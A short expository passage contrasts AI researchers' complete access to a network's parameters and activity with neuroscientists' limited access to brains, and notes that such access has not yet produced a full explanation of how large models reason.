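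AI researchers can read every parameter of a network exactly, record all of its activity, change any part of it and rerun the same problem as often as they like. No neuroscientist can do all of this with a brain. Yet AI researchers still can't fully explain how a large model reasons, which suggests that even complete access to the parts of a working mind does not quickly lead to understanding it.
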